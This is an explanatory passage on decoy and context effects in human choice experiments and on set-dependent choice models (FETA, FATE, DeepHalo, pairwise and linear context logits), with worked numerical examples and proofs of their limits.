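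Simonson asked students to choose between two calculator batteries and showed them a third that they could not choose. The available batteries had an expected life of 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion, or 14 hours with a 4% chance. The 12-hour battery was chosen by 66% of students when the unavailable battery had a 10-hour life and no chance of corrosion, but by only 40% when it had a 16-hour life and a 6% chance. Because the available batteries were the same both times, even a score that depends on the whole set of available options would miss this effect unless its input also included the unavailable one.

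### Evidence from groups and from individuals

Simonson's main experiment compared the choices of different people, so it can show that preferences changed but not which people changed theirs. Random assignment gives the groups roughly the same mix of tastes, so when the $1.90 beer's share rises from 31% to 43%, the decoy must have changed the choices of at least 12 in every 100 students, apart from sampling error. This reasoning works only when regularity is violated. If only the ratio between two shares changes, as in the similarity effect, a mix of people with fixed tastes may explain the change.

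In a within-person design, the same people choose from both sets, so the researcher can see who switched. Huber and colleagues asked 93 of their students to repeat the task two weeks later without the decoys. Excluding the few choices of decoys, the students changed their answer in 109 of 541 cases. In 69 of these, they chose the target only when the decoy was present, and in the other 40 only when it was absent. If carelessness produces equal numbers of switches in each direction, the decoys account for a net shift of 29 choices, or about 5%.

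The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a much smaller difference than the 9.2 points between groups. The researchers thought that many students had simply repeated their earlier answers. If so, within-person designs may underestimate the effect, even though they give the most direct evidence of it. They also show how often people make the same choice both times, which the students did in about 80% of cases. With the rescue plans, too, few choices reversed, but most of those that did went in the direction that the attraction effect predicts.

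### Numbers and pictures

Most studies of the attraction effect describe each option with two numbers. Shoppers rarely choose this way, because they can look at a television's picture or taste a drink. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies that test whether the effect survives in more natural choices. In some of these studies, one group saw only numbers, while another group saw the same options with the chance of winning a gamble shown as a shaded part of a wheel, or a television's picture quality shown as a photograph.

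| Choice | Target's share, numbers only | Target's share, with pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles, 507 people | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The arrows show the effect of adding a decoy to the set. When the options were described only by numbers, the target gained 14 to 24 points, but with pictures the decoy either had almost no effect or appeared to make people choose the target less often.

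The researchers then repeated the television study with 4,033 people who had to answer a question before they could continue reading a website. In the numeric version, 16% chose the decoy, and the target's share barely changed, from 29% to 28%. The attraction effect appeared only after the researchers assumed that everyone who chose the decoy was answering at random, and that equal numbers had picked each of the other televisions at random. With these presumed random answers removed, the target's share rose from 10% to 23% with numbers but barely changed with photographs, at 8% and 7%.

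In another 19 studies, people tasted drinks, ate jelly beans, or chose between things like hotel rooms and films, and at least one attribute was not given as a number. The attraction effect was not significant in any of them. Across all the experiments, the effect was significant in four of the five comparisons that used only numbers and in two of the five where pictures or words accompanied the numbers. It was not significant in any of the 27 studies in which people experienced or saw an attribute without a number.

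Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce five earlier studies that had found the effect with more realistic options, as well as a well-known result from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational*. Ariely reported that 32% of a class chose a combined print and web subscription to *The Economist* over a cheaper web subscription, but that 84% did so when the magazine also offered a print-only subscription for the same price as the combined one.

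*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) cites work by Yang and Lynn (2014) and by Trendl and colleagues (2021) as further reasons to doubt that the attraction effect applies widely.

These null results are a little less clear than they look, because Frederick and colleagues tested for violations of regularity. In the hotel study, the target's share fell from 70% to 67%, so by that test there was no attraction effect. But 13% chose the decoy, and the competitor's share fell further, from 30% to 20%. If the decoy had drawn from both rooms in proportion to their shares, as IIA requires, the target would have dropped to 61%. With 129 people, the study is too small to put much weight on this, but it shows how a decoy can help the target relative to the competitor without raising the target's share. The decoy's 13% share also suggests that many people did not see from the photographs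 that the target was better than the decoy.

### Repulsion

Sometimes adding a decoy makes the target less popular, which Frederick and colleagues call the repulsion effect. In their 19 studies with natural options, the target's share fell in 14 and rose in only three. The share fell partly because some people chose the decoy, which is consistent with any model, so repulsion violates regularity only if the competitor's share rises.

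This happened most clearly with bottled water. When people chose between Volvic and a brand called Penta, 70% chose Volvic. When the researchers added a third brand named "Duck Fart Spring Water", Volvic's share fell to 52%. Only 2% chose the new brand, so Penta's share must have risen from 30% to about 46%. In another study, adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share of the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, although only 6% chose the diluted one.

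Frederick and colleagues suggest that a bad example can make similar options less appealing. A low rating makes a rival's rating look better, but tasting a watery grape drink may put people off grape. The evidence for this is weak. Of the 27 studies, only the one on bottled water had a significant repulsion effect, and the apparent repulsion with television photographs disappeared in the study of 4,033 people. Still, the bottled water result is a reason not to assume that a worse option always helps the option it resembles.

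Experiments on perception, in which people compare shapes, have also found reversals when the three shapes form a triangle on the screen. In *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, Rath and Marupudi describe a consensus that the attraction effect is robust with numbers, while results with perceptual stimuli are inconsistent.

Rath and colleagues suspected that the decoys in these experiments didn't look clearly worse than the target. They designed star-shaped stimuli and checked in pairwise comparisons that people found the decoy worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. This pattern was weaker with the rectangles used in earlier experiments. With the stars, the attraction effect appeared even in the triangular arrangement. So pictures may produce the effect as long as people can see that the decoy is worse than the target.

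### Pooled results

Meta-analyses suggest that violations of IIA are much more reliable than violations of regularity. In *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, Heath and Chatterjee (1995) found that decoys caused violations of IIA throughout the studies they pooled, but caused violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. This pattern is an average with exceptions, such as Simonson's $1.90 beer, whose share rose from 31% to 43% despite its lower quality rating.

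A broader meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?*, covers all three effects, using 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three reliably changed the share of one option relative to another. The attraction and compromise effects only weakly influenced an option's absolute share, which is the share that regularity constrains.

These results are strong evidence against a single logit with per-item scores. The evidence against every mixture of fixed tastes is weaker because it consists mainly of rises in an option's own share, which are real but depend much more on the experiment.

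### When the effects are large

In a 2014 reply to their critics, Huber, Payne and Puto argued that the attraction effect occurs only when a person is nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor and considers both attributes about equally important. The decoy must also be easy to recognize as worse than the target, but not too undesirable.

The experiments largely fit these conditions. When options are described by two numbers, it is easy to see that one beats another, and a student with no strong opinion about beer has little else to base a choice on. Diluted grape drink is plainly worse than normal grape drink, but that gives someone who prefers cherry no reason to switch. Farmer and colleagues found that reversals fade as one option becomes clearly better, which also fits these conditions.

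The reply also makes the effect harder to refute, because a critic who finds no effect may have failed to meet one of the conditions. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the conditions before they add the decoy, as Rath and colleagues did when they checked how people compared the shapes in pairs.

Real shops usually offer more than three options. Two experiments from 2025 varied the number of decoys and options. The attraction effect remained significant in larger sets. Two decoys worked better than one, but adding more than two weakened the effect. Compromise options also interfered with the effect, because decoys could not draw people to the middle option.

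The effect seems to be much smaller in ordinary purchases. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a UK grocery chain. Customers were more likely to buy a wine when the available bottles included one that it beat on price and quality, but the change was only about 1% and depended on each customer's history. The study did not randomise which bottles were available, so differences between shops or seasons could explain part of the effect.

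## Models that add up interactions between items

To reproduce the attraction effect or pick the odd one out, a model needs a score U(x, Q) that changes with the offered set Q. The most general model of this kind is the universal logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden and two colleagues introduced in 1977. It uses the ordinary logit formula but gives each item a separate, unrestricted score in every offered set. It can fit any positive choice probabilities, but it can't predict choices from a new set, because the scores for one set carry no information about the scores for any other. To make such predictions possible, other models compute the scores from parts that different sets share.

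### The expansion by interaction order

One way to find such parts is to write the score of x as a sum:

U(x, Q) = v(x) + Σ v(x | y) + Σ v(x | y, z) + …

The base score v(x) is the same in every set. The first sum runs over every other item y in Q, and the second over every pair of other items. Later sums cover larger groups, up to a single term for all the other items together. Batsell and Polking (1985), in *A New Class of Market Share Models*, expanded the logarithms of ratios between market shares in a similar way. They used this to measure how competing products affect each other's shares, without modelling how shoppers decide. Park and Hahn (1998), in *Direct Estimation of Batsell and Polking's Model*, later gave a simpler way to fit the model. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, give the version for scores.

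Every set-dependent score has such an expansion, because each term is simply what remains after subtracting the smaller ones. The base score is the score of x on its own, v(x | y) is the change when y joins it, and

v(x | y, z) = U(x, {x, y, z}) − v(x) − v(x | y) − v(x | z).

This last term is zero if y and z act separately. A term's interaction order is the number of items in it other than x, so v(x | y) has order one and v(x | y, z) has order two. Some papers count x as well and call v(x | y) a second-order term.

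Zhang and colleagues illustrate the expansion with an invented drinks market that goes back to Batsell and Polking. Consumers choose between a cola and a non-cola, nearly always take Pepsi over Coke, and usually take 7-Up over Sprite. These are some of the market shares:

| Offered set | Pepsi | Coke | 7-Up | Sprite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pepsi, Coke | 98% | 2% | – | – |
| Coke, 7-Up | – | 50% | 50% | – |
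| Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| Coke, 7-Up, Sprite | – | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| All four | 49% | 1% | 45% | 5% |

Terms of order zero and one are enough to reproduce these shares. This is easiest to check with the exponentials of the scores, because adding to a score multiplies its exponential. In one solution, the exponentials start at 1 for Pepsi and Coke, 10 for 7-Up and 10/9 for Sprite. Pepsi's presence multiplies Coke's exponential by 0.02, and Coke's presence multiplies Pepsi's by 0.98. 7-Up multiplies the exponentials of both colas by 10, and Sprite multiplies them by 10/9. With all four drinks on offer, the exponentials are 10.89 for Pepsi, 0.22 for Coke, 10 for 7-Up and 1.11 for Sprite, which give the shares in the last row.

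The multipliers of 10 and 10/9 keep the colas' joint share at one half however many non-colas are on offer. They don't mean that anyone likes cola more when 7-Up or Sprite is available, so a positive term v(x | y) is not proof that y makes x more attractive.

Zhang and colleagues also match terms to the effects found in experiments. A decoy adds a positive term of order one to the target's score, and a similar option adds a negative one. They model the compromise effect with a term of order two, because an option is in the middle only if there is one on each side. But Simonson's television results can be explained without such a term if the $503 television raises the score of the $350 one relative to the $299 one, and the $146 television does the opposite.

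The expansion becomes impractical because of the number of terms. Some are redundant, since only differences between scores affect the probabilities. From a formula that Seshadri and colleagues derive, the number of free parameters that remain is:

| Items in the catalogue | Order 0 only | Up to order 1 | Up to order 2 | All orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 404 | 4,097 |
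| 20 | 19 | 379 | 3,609 | 9,437,185 |

With n items, there are n(n − 1) − 1 parameters up to order one and (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 in total. Learning all of them would require choices from every possible offered set, so most models stop at order one.

### First evaluate, then aggregate

Pfannschmidt and colleagues stop there too, but compute the terms from the features of the items, so that the model can also score items it has never seen. They call it FETA, for First Evaluate Then Aggregate, because it evaluates x against each other item and then averages the results:

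U(x, Q) = U₀(x) + (1 / (|Q| − 1)) × Σ U₁(x, y),

where |Q| is the number of items in Q and the sum runs over every item y in Q other than x. Averaging keeps the scores in roughly the same range whether the set has three items or thirty. A more general version adds averages over pairs and larger groups of other items, but the researchers only build this one.

Their example has four items with these values:

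| Part of the score | Item a | Item b | Item c | Item d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U₀ | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| U₁ beside a | – | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| U₁ beside b | 1.2 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| U₁ beside c | 0.8 | 1.2 | – | 0.8 |
| U₁ beside d | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | – |

When the offered set is {a, b, c}, item a scores −0.8 + (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.2 and item b scores −0.7 + (0.0 + 1.2)/2 = −0.1. Item c scores −0.4, so the model picks a. When d replaces c, item a scores −0.8 + (1.2 + 0.0)/2 = −0.2 and item b scores −0.7 + (0.0 + 1.4)/2 = 0.0. Item d scores −0.3, so the model picks b. This is the same reversal that some students made with the rescue plans. Replacing c with d lowers a's score by 0.4 and raises b's by 0.1, which turns a lead of 0.3 for a into a lead of 0.2 for b.

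One neural network computes U₀ from the features of one item. A second takes the features of two items and returns both U₁(x, y) and U₁(y, x), so it runs only once per pair. The results fill a square table with a row for each item, and an item's score is its base score plus the average of its row. Reordering the items only reorders the rows, so the model is permutation equivariant. Training adjusts both networks together.

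The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of items, because the second network processes every pair. A set of 10 items has 45 pairs, and a set of 1,000 has 499,500.

FETA can solve several of the tasks that a per-item score cannot. For the medoid, let U₁(x, y) be minus the distance between x and y, so the item with the smallest average distance to the others scores highest. For the odd one out, let U₁(x, y) be 1 if x and y belong to different categories and 0 otherwise. Among a cat, a dog and a hammer, the hammer scores 1 and the animals score 0.5 each. FETA can also find the Pareto front, the items that no other item dominates. An item dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Here U₁(x, y) is −1 if y dominates x and 0 otherwise, and the model chooses every item that scores 0.

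### What FETA cannot determine or represent

The same item scores can be split between U₀ and U₁ in more than one way. Adding a number to U₀(x) and subtracting it from U₁(x, y) for every y leaves item x's score unchanged in every set of two or more items, because the average of the pairwise terms falls by that number. In the example, one could raise a's base score from −0.8 to 0 and lower its pairwise terms from 1.2, 0.8 and 0.0 to 0.4, 0.0 and −0.8. Beside b and c, its score would still be 0 + (0.4 + 0.0)/2 = 0.2.

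Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that, with at least four items and enough different sets, this is the only way two versions of the model can give the same scores. One could therefore set every base score to zero without changing any prediction, so a high U₀ in a trained network is not evidence that people like the item for its own sake.

They also prove that, with seven or more items, FETA cannot represent every choice function. Call the items a, b, c, p, q, r and s, and consider six choices:

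| Offered set | Chosen item |
| --- | --- |
| a, b, c, p | a |
| a, b, c, q | a |
| a, b, p, q | b |
| a, b, c, r | b |
| a, b, c, s | b |
| a, b, r, s | a |

The proof looks at a's lead over b, which is U(a, Q) − U(b, Q). In a set of four, this lead has a fixed part and a contribution from each of the two remaining items. Multiplying by three removes the fractions. The fixed part is then m = 3(U₀(a) − U₀(b)) + U₁(a, b) − U₁(b, a), and the contribution of c is g(c) = U₁(a, c) − U₁(b, c), with g(p), g(q) and so on defined in the same way. The first three choices require

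- m + g(c) + g(p) > 0,
- m + g(c) + g(q) > 0,
- m + g(p) + g(q) < 0.

Adding the first two inequalities and subtracting the third gives m + 2g(c) > 0. The last three choices follow the same pattern with a and b swapped, so the same steps give m + 2g(c) < 0. These inequalities cannot both be true, so no functions U₀ and U₁ can produce all six choices.

Roughly, c has to help a when p or q is present, and help b when r or s is present, which is an interaction of order two. All six sets have four items, so the proof also works for a model that adds up pairwise terms instead of averaging them. It is less clear that anyone chooses this way. Pfannschmidt and colleagues also point out that a model that can represent everything may overfit.

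A different limit applies if the parts of FETA are linear. Suppose U₀(x) = b·x and U₁(x, y) = c·x + d·y, where b, c and d are now lists of weights, and b·x means multiplying each feature of x by its weight and adding up the results. Pfannschmidt and colleagues note that the score of x still depends on the other items in a way that differs from item to item, because x is left out of its own average. This is true, but the dependence is very weak. The sum of d·y over the other items equals the sum over the whole set minus d·x, so

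U(x, Q) = (b + c − d/(|Q| − 1))·x + a term that is the same for every item in Q.

The set therefore affects the ranking only through its size. With a single feature, b + c = 1 and d = 2, the model ranks smaller values higher in pairs, ranks all values equally in sets of three, and ranks larger values higher in bigger sets. But it has one fixed ranking for all sets of the same size, just like a per-item score, so its ranking could not reverse between the two versions of the rescue problem. For the ranking to depend on which items are present, U₁ has to do more than add a term for x to a term for y, and multiplying their features is enough.

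### A number for each ordered pair of items

Seshadri and colleagues keep the terms of order zero and one but use no features. Each ordered pair of items has its own number u(x, z), which is the push or pull of z on the score of x, and

U(x, Q) = Σ u(x, z),

where the sum runs over every other item z in Q. The model needs no separate base score. If u(x, z) = v(x | z) − v(z), then adding up these numbers gives v(x) plus all the pairwise terms, minus a total that is the same for every item in the set. There are n(n − 1) numbers, and one is redundant because adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing.

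The model can produce large reversals. In one example, u(a, b) and u(a, c) are 0.69, u(b, a) and u(c, a) are 2.78, and u(b, c) and u(c, b) are −3.48. When only a and b are available, a scores 0.69 and b scores 2.78, so people choose a 11% of the time. Adding c raises a's score to 1.39 and lowers b's to −0.69, because u(b, c) is strongly negative. The share of people choosing a rises to 80%, which violates regularity, so no random utility model can reproduce this example.

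Fitting the model is a convex problem, so standard methods find the best fit. But Seshadri and colleagues prove that the data must include offered sets of more than one size. If people only ever choose from pairs, for example, adding the same amount to both u(x, z) and u(z, x) changes none of the probabilities. Choices from every set of two different sizes are enough, except when the sizes are two and n. In the example, someone who knew only the three shares of 80%, 10% and 10% could infer nothing about choices from pairs. Under a logit with per-item scores, the same shares would mean that people choose a over b 89% of the time.

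The number of parameters becomes a problem with larger catalogues. In one dataset, people saw three nature photographs at a time and picked the one least like the other two. There were 120 photographs, so the full model has 14,279 parameters, but the data contain only 3,355 choices. The researchers therefore also fit a smaller version in which each item has two short lists of numbers, one for its role as a candidate and one for its effect on other items. In this version, u(x, z) is calculated by multiplying each number in x's candidate list by the matching number in z's effect list and adding up the products. With two numbers in each list, this version has 480 parameters.

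In the fitted model, similar photographs had similar lists. For most photographs, the product of the photograph's own two lists was negative, so adding a second copy would make the first less likely to be chosen, as one would expect when people pick the odd one out. Because every set had three photographs, the choices alone could not determine the parameters, so the researchers added a penalty that favours small values.

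The model also provides a test of IIA, because it includes the logit with per-item scores as a special case. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods when both are fitted to the same data. A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the observed choices. If IIA holds and there are enough data, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom, one for each extra parameter. An unusually large value is evidence against IIA.

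In simulations with six items, the test, which then has 24 extra parameters, wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should at the 5% level. A similar test based on the universal logit, which has 124 extra parameters, rejected IIA far too often unless there were a lot of data. Seshadri and colleagues then applied their test to surveys of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travel to work and to the shops, and got a p-value of 10⁻⁷. This is strong evidence against a single logit for all travellers, but the surveys pool many people's choices, so a mixture of fixed tastes could also explain the result.

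### Sets that change the weights of features

A new product has no place in a table of pushes and pulls. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, avoid this problem by letting the offered set change how much each feature counts. In their linear context logit, the score is

U(x, Q) = (θ + A x̄)·x,

where θ is a list of base weights, one for each feature, and x̄ is the average of the features over all the items in Q. A is a table of numbers, and the entry in row p and column q is the effect of the average of feature q on the weight of feature p. With d features there are d² + d parameters, however many items there are.

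In their example, a diner chooses between restaurants described by price, speed of service and wine selection, with zero as the average of each. The base weights are −1 for price and 1 for each of the other two. When the average price in the set rises by one, the weight of speed falls by one and the weight of wine rises by one. Burger Express has features (−1, 2, −1) and Steak Deluxe has (1, 0, 1). Quick Taco has a price of −1, and Château Caviar has a price of 1. The model then gives:

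| Offered set | Average price | Weight of speed | Weight of wine | Lead of Burger Express over Steak Deluxe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both, plus Quick Taco | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both, plus Château Caviar | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The diner is about 7 times as likely to choose Burger Express as Steak Deluxe when they are the only options. The ratio rises to 28 when the taco restaurant joins them and falls to about 2 when Château Caviar does.

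Multiplying out the formula shows that this is another model of order one. Each other item y adds a term to the score of x, made of products between a feature of x and a feature of y. The proof with seven items therefore also applies here for sets of equal size. However, the model is easy to fit and interpret. The fitting problem is convex, and the best fit is unique if the data contain enough sets (at least d + 1) with different average features and enough different items within them.

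Each entry of A is a possible explanation of behaviour. When Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to hotel bookings, they found that users who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more. They suggest that seeing many sale tags makes people feel better about an expensive choice, but stress that such findings are correlations. A booking site may well show different hotels to people who tend to spend more.

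They also found that the weights did not always change in the way the model assumes. In the model, a feature's weight must return to the same base value when every average is zero, whichever average had moved it. A second version removes this restriction by mixing d logits, one for each feature whose average can influence the weights. It has 2d² + d parameters, and fitting it is no longer a convex problem. The mixture could describe one person who combines several influences or a population in which each person responds to only one. These two interpretations give identical probabilities, so they cannot be told apart from the data.

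### DeepHalo, layer by layer

Modeling interactions above order one usually means losing control of them. An ordinary neural network that takes the whole set as input applies non-linear functions to mixtures of all the items, which creates interactions of every order. Zhang and colleagues designed DeepHalo so that each layer raises the interaction order by exactly one.

The model starts by passing the features of each item through a shared neural network, which returns a list of numbers z⁰(x). This depends on x alone. The first layer then does three things:

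- It averages z⁰ over the set and computes H summary numbers m₁, …, m_H from the average. Each is a weighted sum.
- It passes z⁰(x) through H non-linear functions φ₁, …, φ_H.
- It multiplies each summary number by the matching function and adds the average of the products to z⁰(x).

In symbols,

z¹(x) = z⁰(x) + (1/H) × Σ mₕ φₕ(z⁰(x)).

Each summary number is an average of separate contributions from the items in the set. Multiplying it by a function of x gives a sum of terms that each involve x and at most one other item, so the interaction order is one.

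The second layer repeats these steps but averages z¹ instead of z⁰. Since z¹(y) involves y and another item w, multiplying it by a function of x gives terms that involve x, y and w, which have order two. After L layers, the order is at most L. The score of x is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer.

In a simplified version, each item has a single number z, m is the average of these numbers over the set, and φ leaves its input unchanged. The first layer gives z + mz = z(1 + m). The average of these values is m(1 + m), so the second layer gives z(1 + m) + m(1 + m)z = z(1 + m)², and the third gives z(1 + m)³. The square contains m², which includes products of two items' numbers, and the cube contains m³, which includes products of three.

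This works because DeepHalo applies its non-linear functions only to the item's own starting numbers z⁰(x), and only averages and multiplies what comes from the other items. Strictly, the limit on the order holds only among sets of the same size, because dividing by the number of items lets the size of the set have its own effect. The same is true of FETA.

Adding one order per layer would require very deep networks for large sets. In a variant of DeepHalo, each layer squares its values, which doubles the order, so L layers reach order 2^(L−1). Eight layers are enough for a set of 100 items. Zhang and colleagues tested this variant on random choice probabilities for sets of 15, which can contain interactions up to order 14 and should therefore need five layers. With about 500,000 parameters in every network, the error in the fitted probabilities was 0.042 with three layers, 0.016 with four,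 0.014 with five and 0.013 with six. Most of the improvement came from going from three layers to four, although four layers reach only order 8.

Their universality theorem covers items without features, where each item is a label in a fixed catalogue. In this setting, one layer with enough summary numbers is the same as Seshadri and colleagues' model. Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that L sufficiently wide layers can represent all interactions up to order L, so a deep and wide enough network can approximate any choice probabilities. A network that could represent every pattern of choice among 20 items would still need millions of parameters. For items with features, the paper proves that every permutation-equivariant score can be expanded by interaction order, but not that DeepHalo can approximate every such score.

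### Reading the effects from a trained model

Choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they determine what Zhang and colleagues call relative context effects, but not the individual terms of the expansion. The relative effect of z on x and y is the change in the logarithm of the ratio between their choice probabilities when z is added to the set. For a pair of added items, it is the change when both are added, minus the effects that each has separately.

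In the drinks market, Coke and 7-Up have equal shares when nothing else is on offer, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0. Adding Pepsi changes it to log(0.01/0.50) = −3.9, and adding Sprite changes it to log(0.50/0.45) = 0.1. With both, it is log(0.01/0.45) = −3.8, which is the sum of the two changes, so Pepsi and Sprite have no joint effect beyond their separate effects. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer DeepHalo on 2,000 simulated choices from each set and calculated the relative effects from its scores. Pepsi lowered Coke's score relative to both 7-Up and Sprite, as the invented consumers' habits imply.

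One could also train an ordinary network, expand its scores afterwards and keep only the low-order terms. Zhang and colleagues tried this on simulated choices with no interactions above order two, and compared how well each model fitted its training data (lower losses are better):

| Model | Terms kept | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepHalo | Up to order 2 | 0.092 |
| Ordinary network | Up to order 2 | 0.764 |
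| Ordinary network | Up to order 3 | 1.643 |
| Ordinary network | Up to order 9 | 0.091 |

The ordinary network fitted the choices well only when all its terms were included. It had spread a simple pattern over many orders, and its high-order terms offset errors in the low-order ones, so the low-order terms alone described the choices poorly. This is the best argument for limiting the order during training. The limit barely worsened the fit on the San Francisco shopping trips, where a DeepHalo restricted to order two had a training loss of 1.534, compared with 1.533 for one with all orders.

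Even when the order of interactions is limited, the calculated effects are only as accurate as the model's predictions for the sets used to calculate them. Calculating the joint effect of two items on x and y requires predictions for four sets: x and y alone, x and y with each of the two items separately, and x and y with both. The proof that choices determine these effects assumes data on every set that contains x and y. If people had only chosen from sets of fifteen items, the model would still produce numbers for these effects, but they would be extrapolations.

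## Models that judge each item against a summary of the set

A model can find the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a hammer without comparing the items in pairs. It needs only each item's category and one number about the set, the share of items that are animals, which here is two thirds. If an item's score is minus the share of its own category, each animal scores −2/3 and the hammer wins with −1/3. If a saw replaces the dog, the share of animals falls to one third, and the same rule picks the cat. A score computed from each item alone can't solve this task, because the hammer must beat the cat in the first set and lose to it in the second.

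Pfannschmidt and colleagues call this approach FATE, for First Aggregate Then Evaluate. It reverses the order of FETA, their model that compares an item with each of the others and then averages the results.

### One average for the whole set

FATE computes the score of x as

U(x, Q) = U′(x, z), where z = (1/|Q|) × Σ φ(y),

and the sum runs over every item y in Q, including x itself. The function φ, called the embedding, turns the features of one item into a list of numbers. Averaging these lists gives the summary z, and U′ then scores x from its own features and the summary. In practice φ and U′ are neural networks, and training adjusts both together. The average is the same in whatever order the items arrive, so the model is permutation equivariant and accepts sets of any size.

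In an example from the paper, the embedding is a single number:

| Part of the model | Item a | Item b | Item c | Item d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding φ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Score U′ if the average is 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Score U′ if the average is 3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The average for {a, b, c} is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, so the model picks a. The average for {a, b, d} is (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3, so it picks b. The third item affects a and b only through the average. Any other item with an embedding of 3 would have the same effect on them as c.

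FATE computes the average once per set, so the computation needed for a prediction grows in proportion to the number of items. For a set of 1,000 items, FATE runs each of its two networks 1,000 times, while FETA runs its pairwise network 499,500 times.

FATE suits tasks where some overall property of the set determines the choice. One example is choosing the medoid, the point with the smallest total distance to the others. If φ leaves the features unchanged and U′ is minus the distance between x and z, the model picks the point nearest the average. For points at 0, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the model correctly picks 4. But for points at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 18, the average is 6, so the model picks 9, although the medoid is 2. Pfannschmidt and colleagues found that the point nearest the average is also the medoid in about 90% of random sets of ten points with five features.

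A longer embedding removes this error. Suppose every point lies at a whole number from 0 to 18, and φ(y) is a list of 19 numbers with a 1 at y's position and 0 everywhere else. The average of these lists gives the share of points at each position, so U′ can calculate the average distance from x exactly. The same encoding lets FATE reproduce any FETA model on a finite catalogue, but the list then needs one entry for every item in the catalogue.

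### Why one number can identify any set

Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that FATE can represent every choice function on finite sets, provided that the possible items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mathematicians call such a collection of items countable. FETA has no such guarantee once there are seven or more items. Surprisingly, the proof needs an embedding of only one number:

- Give each item its own prime number (2 for the first item, 3 for the second, 5 for the third, and so on), and let φ(x) be the logarithm of x's prime.
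- Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the primes, so the average for Q is log(P)/|Q|, where P is the product of the primes of all the items in Q.
- Suppose that another set Q′, whose primes have the product P′, has the same average. Then |Q′| × log(P) = |Q| × log(P′), so P multiplied by itself |Q′| times equals P′ multiplied by itself |Q| times.
- A whole number has only one factorization into primes. The primes on the left belong to the items in Q and those on the right to the items in Q′, so the two sets contain the same items.

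No two sets therefore share an average, so U′(x, z) can be 1 if the choice function picks x from the set whose average is z, and 0 otherwise. Taking the highest score reproduces any single-choice function, and a threshold of 1/2 reproduces any subset-choice function. For the rescue plans, with the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 for a, b, c and d, the average is log(30)/3 = 1.134 for {a, b, c} and log(42)/3 = 1.246 for {a, b, d}. A U′ that gives 1 to a at 1.134 and 1 to b at 1.246 represents a student who reverses.

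The proof does not establish whether a network can learn the choice function from data. Its U′ is a table with one answer for each offered set, so a choice from one set gives no information about the choice from any other. U′ would also need extreme precision, because with 20 items, 1,048,575 averages lie between 0.69 and 4.26, and the typical gap between neighbours is about 0.000003. Neural networks generalize by giving similar outputs for similar inputs, but that does not help here because sets with similar averages may have no items in common. The second and fifth items have an average of 1.748, the first and seventh 1.763, and the third and fourth 1.778.

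When features such as price can take any value, the possible items are no longer countable. *Deep Sets*, a paper discussed below, could then prove an exact result of this kind only for sets of a fixed size. Later work found how long the summary must be if small changes in the features may cause only small changes in the embedding and the output. For models that add up the embeddings, *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives this length as M for sets of up to M numbers. So for 30 hotels described only by price, a model that can approximate every continuous function of the set needs a summary of 30 numbers, as many as there are prices. Shorter summaries work only when the choice depends on something simpler than the full list. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) notes that some exact representations by sums are discontinuous everywhere, which a network could hardly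 learn.

A trained embedding is also hard to interpret, because different embeddings can give the same scores. For example, reversing the sign of every number in φ leaves the scores unchanged if U′ reverses the signs back.

### Where the model has to be non-linear

Suppose both parts of FATE are linear, so that φ(x) is a list of weighted sums of x's features and U′(x, z) = c·x + d·z. The term d·z then adds the same amount to every item in the set, so only the per-item score c·x affects the choice. A linear FATE therefore ranks items the same way in every set, whereas a linear FETA can change its ranking with the size of the set.

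U′ has to be non-linear for the set to change the order of the items, though Pfannschmidt and colleagues conclude only that φ or U′ has to be. If U′ just adds d·z to c·x, the order stays the same however complicated the embedding φ is, because d·z is one number for the whole set. The embedding can be linear. Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit, which lets the average features of the set change the weight of each feature, is a FATE model whose embedding leaves the features unchanged. The set can still change the order because the model multiplies the features of x by the averages.

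### Averages, sums and repeated items

The proof with primes assumes that no set contains the same item twice. Suppose the task is to choose every item that appears only once. In {1, 2} both items qualify, and in {1, 1, 2, 2} neither does. But both collections have the same average embedding, (φ(1) + φ(2))/2, whatever φ is. FATE therefore gives item 1 the same score in both, so any fixed threshold misclassifies it in one of them.

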